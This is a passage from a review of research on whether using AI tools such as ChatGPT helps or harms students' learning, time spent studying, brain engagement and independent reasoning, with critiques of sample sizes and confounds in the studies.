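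The average somewhat overstates AI's benefits. The simple average of the four largest trials (the first three in the table and one in Nigeria with 759 students) is only about 0.09 SD. Several of the biggest gains come from trials with fewer than 200 students. Small trials often go unpublished when they find no effect, which would make the published results look too favourable. The pool also leaves out working adults, such as Shen and Tamkin's programmers, and trials that compare AI with another form of teaching, such as Kestin and Miller's.

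Better AI models do not seem to have made much difference to learning so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT versions or between longer and shorter courses.

### Time saved on studying

Contractor and Reyes gave all their students the same amount of time, and nearly everyone used it. Students doing homework can stop when they finish, so if AI halves the time an assignment takes, they could learn more per minute and still learn less overall.

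*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined this with records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that AI could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *PAUSE* (2026) evidently describes the same research, based on 3.2 million interactions over ten years. Study time on the problems most suited to AI fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and students later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so something else could have changed their habits, but the records cover a much longer period than any of the experiments.

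A study of Chinese secondary school students, cited by Contractor and Reyes, supports the same conclusion. The loss in exam scores from AI was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored just as well.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of users linked to elite competitions that forbid AI. People who know they will have to perform without AI may take more care to keep practising, but the competitions also select people who are unusually good at learning.

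### Brain activity and self-reported thinking

Much of the public discussion of AI and thinking goes back to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over about four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, meaning that different parts of their brains were less coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

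One would expect less brain activity when a machine does much of the writing. It indicates less effort during the task, not a loss of ability. The more worrying finding is that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. However, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session. Some of them no longer had ChatGPT, and the others were using it for the first time. With nine people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, several times larger than most effects in the learning trials.

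The people who had never used ChatGPT also had more practice writing essays unaided, which could explain a difference even if ChatGPT did no harm to the brain. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that its results should be interpreted more conservatively.

Surveys of how people think when they use AI are larger but don't measure thinking directly. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people with more confidence in the AI engaged in less critical thinking. Trust in AI may make people careless, or people may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little critical thought.

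People are also poor judges of what AI does to their learning. In the Turkish experiment, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. At Middlebury, students with and without AI rated their knowledge about equally, although their test scores differed. The students without AI guessed AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

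*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students could enter a "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing work to AI weakens their skills and weaker skills make them rely on AI more. This is plausible, but the study raises it only as a possibility. Testing it would require repeatedly measuring the same students' unaided skills.

### Skills beyond the task

Worries about independent thinking concern whether people can judge an argument or tackle an unfamiliar problem for themselves. Most of the experiments, however, tested only the material that people had just studied, such as fractions or a programming library.

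The largest exception is *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 6,000 American middle-school students using mathematics practice software, some versions of which included AI help. A week later, the students took a test on material they had practised and material they had not. The clearest sign of a benefit came from combining AI help with a rule that students master each step before moving on, but the effect was only marginally significant and mostly limited to the practised material.

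| Experiment | Time from using AI to the last test | What the last test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Same session | Similar mathematics problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Same session, about an hour in total | The same programming library |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Same session, about 15 minutes in total | More fraction problems |
| Contractor and Reyes | About a week | The same topic, with a new essay question |
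| Oreopoulos and colleagues | A week | Practised and unpractised mathematics |

Contractor and Reyes's second essay required students to build an argument without help, so it came closer to testing independent thinking than a multiple-choice test, though it covered a topic they had studied the week before. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles, which depend more on reasoning than on knowledge. People who asked for simulated AI help did worse once it was gone, and they asked for it more often when it cost them less. But participants chose whether to ask, so people who were struggling may have asked more often.

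A direct test would be to give some students unrestricted access to AI for a year or more, limit it for others, and then ask both groups to reason about a subject neither had studied. This would be hard to run because most students already use AI and few would agree to stop.

These experiments also provide little evidence on whether young people are more at risk than older people. In 2025, Michael Gerlich found that heavier AI use was associated with weaker critical thinking, most strongly among the youngest users, but people who already disliked demanding mental work may have used AI more. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers that offers a better comparison, at least by experience. After working with an AI drafting assistant, senior lawyers did better on later work without it, but junior lawyers did not.
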